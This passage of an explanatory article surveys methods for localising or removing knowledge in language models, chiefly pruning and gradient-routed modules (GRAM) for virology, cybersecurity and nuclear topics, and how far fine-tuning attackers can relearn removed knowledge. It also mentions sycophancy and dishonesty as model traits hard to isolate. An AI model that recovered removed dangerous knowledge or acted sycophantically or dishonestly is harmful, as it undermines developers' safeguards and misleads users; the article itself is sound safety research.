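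Michaud and colleagues continued training the networks with this penalty on the subtask they wanted to keep. They could then delete more neurons without losing that subtask, and they could not recover the unwanted family at any level of pruning.

### Pruning compared with distillation

Distillation, the usual way to make a small model from a large one, trains the small model to match the large one's output probabilities. Michaud and colleagues compared it with pruning on two more natural tasks.

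For the first, they started with a network that recognises all ten handwritten digits and made smaller networks that recognise only even digits and had to reach 97% accuracy. At a given size, the pruned networks needed less data than distilled ones or ones trained from scratch. Pruning could also produce smaller networks, since the other methods did not consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

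The second task was predicting Python code. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B and retrained it on Python, then compared it with small models distilled from Llama-3.1-8B. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned models had a substantially lower loss. Part of this advantage must come from Llama's original pretraining, because the distilled models started from random weights. The comparison is relevant to developers who already have a suitable general model.

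The group penalty was less useful for Llama than for the toy networks. With it, more neurons could be pruned from Llama before the loss rose further, but the penalty itself raised the loss slightly from the start. Pruning without the penalty and then retraining seemed more efficient overall.

Pruning neurons at random did more damage at first than pruning them by estimated importance, but the two methods performed equally well after retraining. In one case both pruned models returned to the original model's loss of about 1.30. Llama does not appear to have separate sets of Python and non-Python neurons, or at least none that can be found with this importance score. Michaud and colleagues did not test what the pruned Llama models could still do outside Python, so their results do not show that the models lost other abilities, which is the kind of narrowness that matters for safety.

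### Choosing where new learning goes

Gradient routing controls which weights each piece of training text can change. Suppose a model has a general set of weights, A, and a removable set, B, and is being trained on a virology paper. Ordinary training would update both sets. Gradient routing still uses both to predict the next word but discards the update to A, so only B changes. Because A already contributes grammar and basic biology to the prediction, B learns mainly what A does not supply.

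In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a variant in which only designated removable weights update when a model learns dangerous material. Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, then built a larger version called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026).

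GRAM adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to the MLP of every layer for each category of dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses. In the main experiment, the model has 800 million parameters and each layer's ordinary MLP has 6,400 neurons. Each layer also has four modules of 640 neurons each, which cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code.

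1. Each batch of text carries a label, either general or one of the four categories.
2. On a general batch, the ordinary weights make the prediction and update as usual. In a fifth of cases, one randomly chosen module also takes part and updates, so that the model learns to handle general text whether or not a module is present.
3. On a virology batch, the ordinary weights and the virology module make the prediction together, and the other modules stay off. The virology module always updates. The ordinary weights update only half the time.
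4. After training, the developer deletes the virology module or leaves it in place, depending on who will use the model.

A single model with four modules has 16 possible configurations. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen during dual-use text, which is a simplified account of the third step. Freezing them every time separates knowledge more cleanly but lowers general performance. In a small model trained on children's stories, full freezing gave scores of 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics, compared with 0.97 and 0.89 without freezing.

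### What deleting a module removes

These scores are compute ratios, which compare a model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. A ratio of 0.7 means the model predicts a given kind of text as well as the ordinary model did after 70% of its training. Loss falls more slowly as training goes on, so a ratio somewhat below 1 can correspond to a small difference in loss.

The most complete results come from the experiment on children's stories, in which a 26-million-parameter model had a module for each of four topics, such as alien encounters. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three alternatives. Data filtering trains a separate model for each configuration, leaving the unwanted topics out of the training data. The adapter method trains one model on general text, freezes it and adds a LoRA module for each topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions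 on unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Deleting a module had almost the same effect as never training on the topic. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had not seen, because most of what helps a model predict one children's story also helps it predict any other.

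The 800-million-parameter models were trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each dual-use category. On general, kept and removed text, GRAM and the adapters gave results close to those of filtering. Filtering used five times as much training compute, because it needed a separate run for each of five configurations.

Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models gain mostly general language skill from any text, while larger ones also learn details specific to a subject, which a model without that subject cannot acquire elsewhere. The trend is relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and they note that larger models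 still predict the removed subjects better than smaller ones in absolute terms. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

To save memory, developers often add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. In most of the GRAM runs below 5 billion parameters, this let gradients from general text leak into the modules. Correcting the leak in a 200-million-parameter model raised the score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the score on removed subjects (0.70 before, 0.69 after). The 5-billion-parameter run used the corrected procedure, which explains why its score on virology text, with the module in place, rose above the trend.

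### Whether the removed knowledge comes back

To test relearning on the dual-use subjects, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from a removed category, about half a million tokens. They trained for up to 200 epochs and recorded the lowest loss. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt. The last column of the table shows the same contrast for removed stories, with MaxEnt's score returning almost to 1.

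Resistance also improved with model size, but the test became easier to pass because the attacker always had half a million tokens, while the models' training data grew about a hundredfold from the smallest to the largest. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

All these scores measure how well a model predicts text, not whether someone could still get useful help with a pathogen from a model without its virology module. The researchers also did not apply instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, either of which could strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

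### Missing labels and combined modules

Filtering fails when dangerous text is unlabelled, because the text stays in the training set. Roland and colleagues simulated this by removing half of the labels in an experiment with a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and the adapters treated unlabelled text as general, while GRAM used and updated all its modules on unlabelled batches. GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. GRAM's score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

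The proposed explanation, called absorption, is that once labelled examples have made a module good at virology, unlabelled virology text also tends to produce its largest updates there, so the knowledge accumulates in that module. Roland and colleagues have not tested this mechanism directly. They also removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier would probably miss certain kinds of dangerous text more than others.

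GRAM modules also combined better than adapters. With all four modules on, virology performance was as good as with the virology module alone, although training in this experiment had never activated all four together. Switching on all the adapters worsened performance in every category. In the children's stories, raising the number of modules from 4 to 20 left general performance at about 0.88, while scores on removed topics rose modestly.

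*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a related method developed at about the same time. According to Roland and colleagues, this method uses sparse masks to isolate many individual facts, while GRAM isolates a few broad subjects.

### A penalty that makes activations easier to decompose

Other penalties shape a general property of the network without assigning any subject to a location. One adds the training loss of sparse autoencoders to the loss of the language model itself:

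prediction loss + average over positions of λ × (reconstruction error / size of the activations) + sparsity loss

The language model then learns activations that a few features can reconstruct well. Dividing the error by the size of the activations prevents the model from reducing the error just by shrinking them.

A small experiment tried this on a four-layer model that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. After training, the experimenters discarded the autoencoders and fitted new ones to check that the language model itself had changed. With about 50 features active, replacing activations with the new autoencoders' reconstructions usually damaged predictions less than in models trained without the penalty, though one layer improved less reliably. The penalised models also had a slightly lower prediction loss, possibly because the penalty reduced overfitting to a small text repeated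 many times during training.

The main drawback is having to train an autoencoder at every chosen point alongside the model, which the experimenters expect to be impractical for most purposes. A strong penalty also makes the model's predictions worse. Better reconstruction does not guarantee better interpretability, because a model could lower the penalty by combining several concepts in one feature. The experimenters saw no sign of this, but they did not measure interpretability systematically.

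### A penalty on uniform connections

Stahlberg and Kumar (2025), in *The Role of Outgoing Connection Heterogeneity in Feedforward Layers*, penalised MLP neurons that write with equal strength to every entry of the residual stream. For each neuron, they divide the absolute size of each outgoing weight by the total, which gives a list of shares r. Their preferred penalty is

−(standard deviation of r)

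If a neuron has four outgoing weights of equal size, every share is 0.25 and the penalty is 0. If the weights are 3, −1, 0 and 0, the shares are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the penalty is about −0.31, so training favours the second set of weights. Stahlberg and Kumar call this penalty the non-uniform connectivity loss. It is added to the training loss like a regularisation term, but they do not regard it as regularisation because they want to make neurons more useful rather than make the network sparse.

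They applied it while fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models on school mathematics (GSM8K) and short Python problems (MBPP).

| Model | Mathematics, ordinary | Mathematics, with penalty | Python, ordinary | Python, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 44.7% | 45.9% | 30.6% | 31.6% |
| 9B | 77.8% | 80.5% | 56.0% | 55.2% |
| 27B | 82.0% | 85.1% | 64.0% | 65.0% |

Five of the six results improved, and one became slightly worse. Three PaLM 2 models gained between 0.2 and 3 points on mathematics and language understanding. The method takes a few lines of code, but the penalty's strength needs tuning, and useful values spanned six powers of ten. Applying the same penalty to attention's outgoing weights gave no benefit.

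A pruning test suggests that neurons with uneven connections matter in ordinary models too. Stahlberg and Kumar removed a quarter of the MLP neurons from Gemma-2B without retraining. The average benchmark score fell from 59.2 to 45.0 when they removed the neurons with the most uniform connections, to 38.8 when they chose neurons at random, and to 23.4 when they removed those with the smallest outgoing weights. Weight size was again a poor guide to which neurons could be removed. The researchers did not test whether uneven neurons are easier to interpret or whether the penalty changes any behaviour other than task accuracy.

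### Structure planned in training and structure found afterwards

Developers need no labels or list of dangerous subjects to apply penalties on clusters, connection lengths or uniform connections, or to limit the number of nonzero weights, as in weight-sparse transformers. However, they can't choose which part of the model learns what, and have to inspect the finished model to find out.

GRAM offers that control, but the developer has to choose the categories before pretraining and label a large amount of text. Roland and colleagues could label whole datasets by source, such as biomedical papers from one archive. If a new danger were discovered after training, the developer would have no module for it to delete. Subjects also overlap. Much of virology, for example, is ordinary cell biology. When a harmful skill consists mostly of general knowledge, neither GRAM nor filtering can remove it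 cleanly.

Methods that search a finished model can address problems discovered after training, and they need far fewer examples. Orgad and colleagues needed only a few hundred harmful requests to choose which weights to prune, whereas each GRAM module needed about 40 million labelled tokens. But their method relied on whatever separation training had produced, and a little harmful fine-tuning restored much of the behaviour that pruning had removed.

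A search can also work without labels. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* breaks a network's weights into small components and groups those that tend to matter on the same inputs, even across layers. It recovered the known circuits in artificial models. In a real model, someone would still have to work out what each group does, and the method would have little to group for a trait that seldom appears in the sample inputs.

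Traits such as sycophancy and dishonesty are harder to route into a module than subjects are, because they can appear in text on any topic and no archive collects examples of them. To route sycophancy, a developer would need to label answers that agree with a mistaken user separately from those that agree with a user who is right. Absorption might compensate for incomplete labels, but the experiments tested it only on subject matter. Without any labelled examples, gradient routing cannot assign the trait to a module, so the trait may develop in the general weights, which the developer cannot delete.
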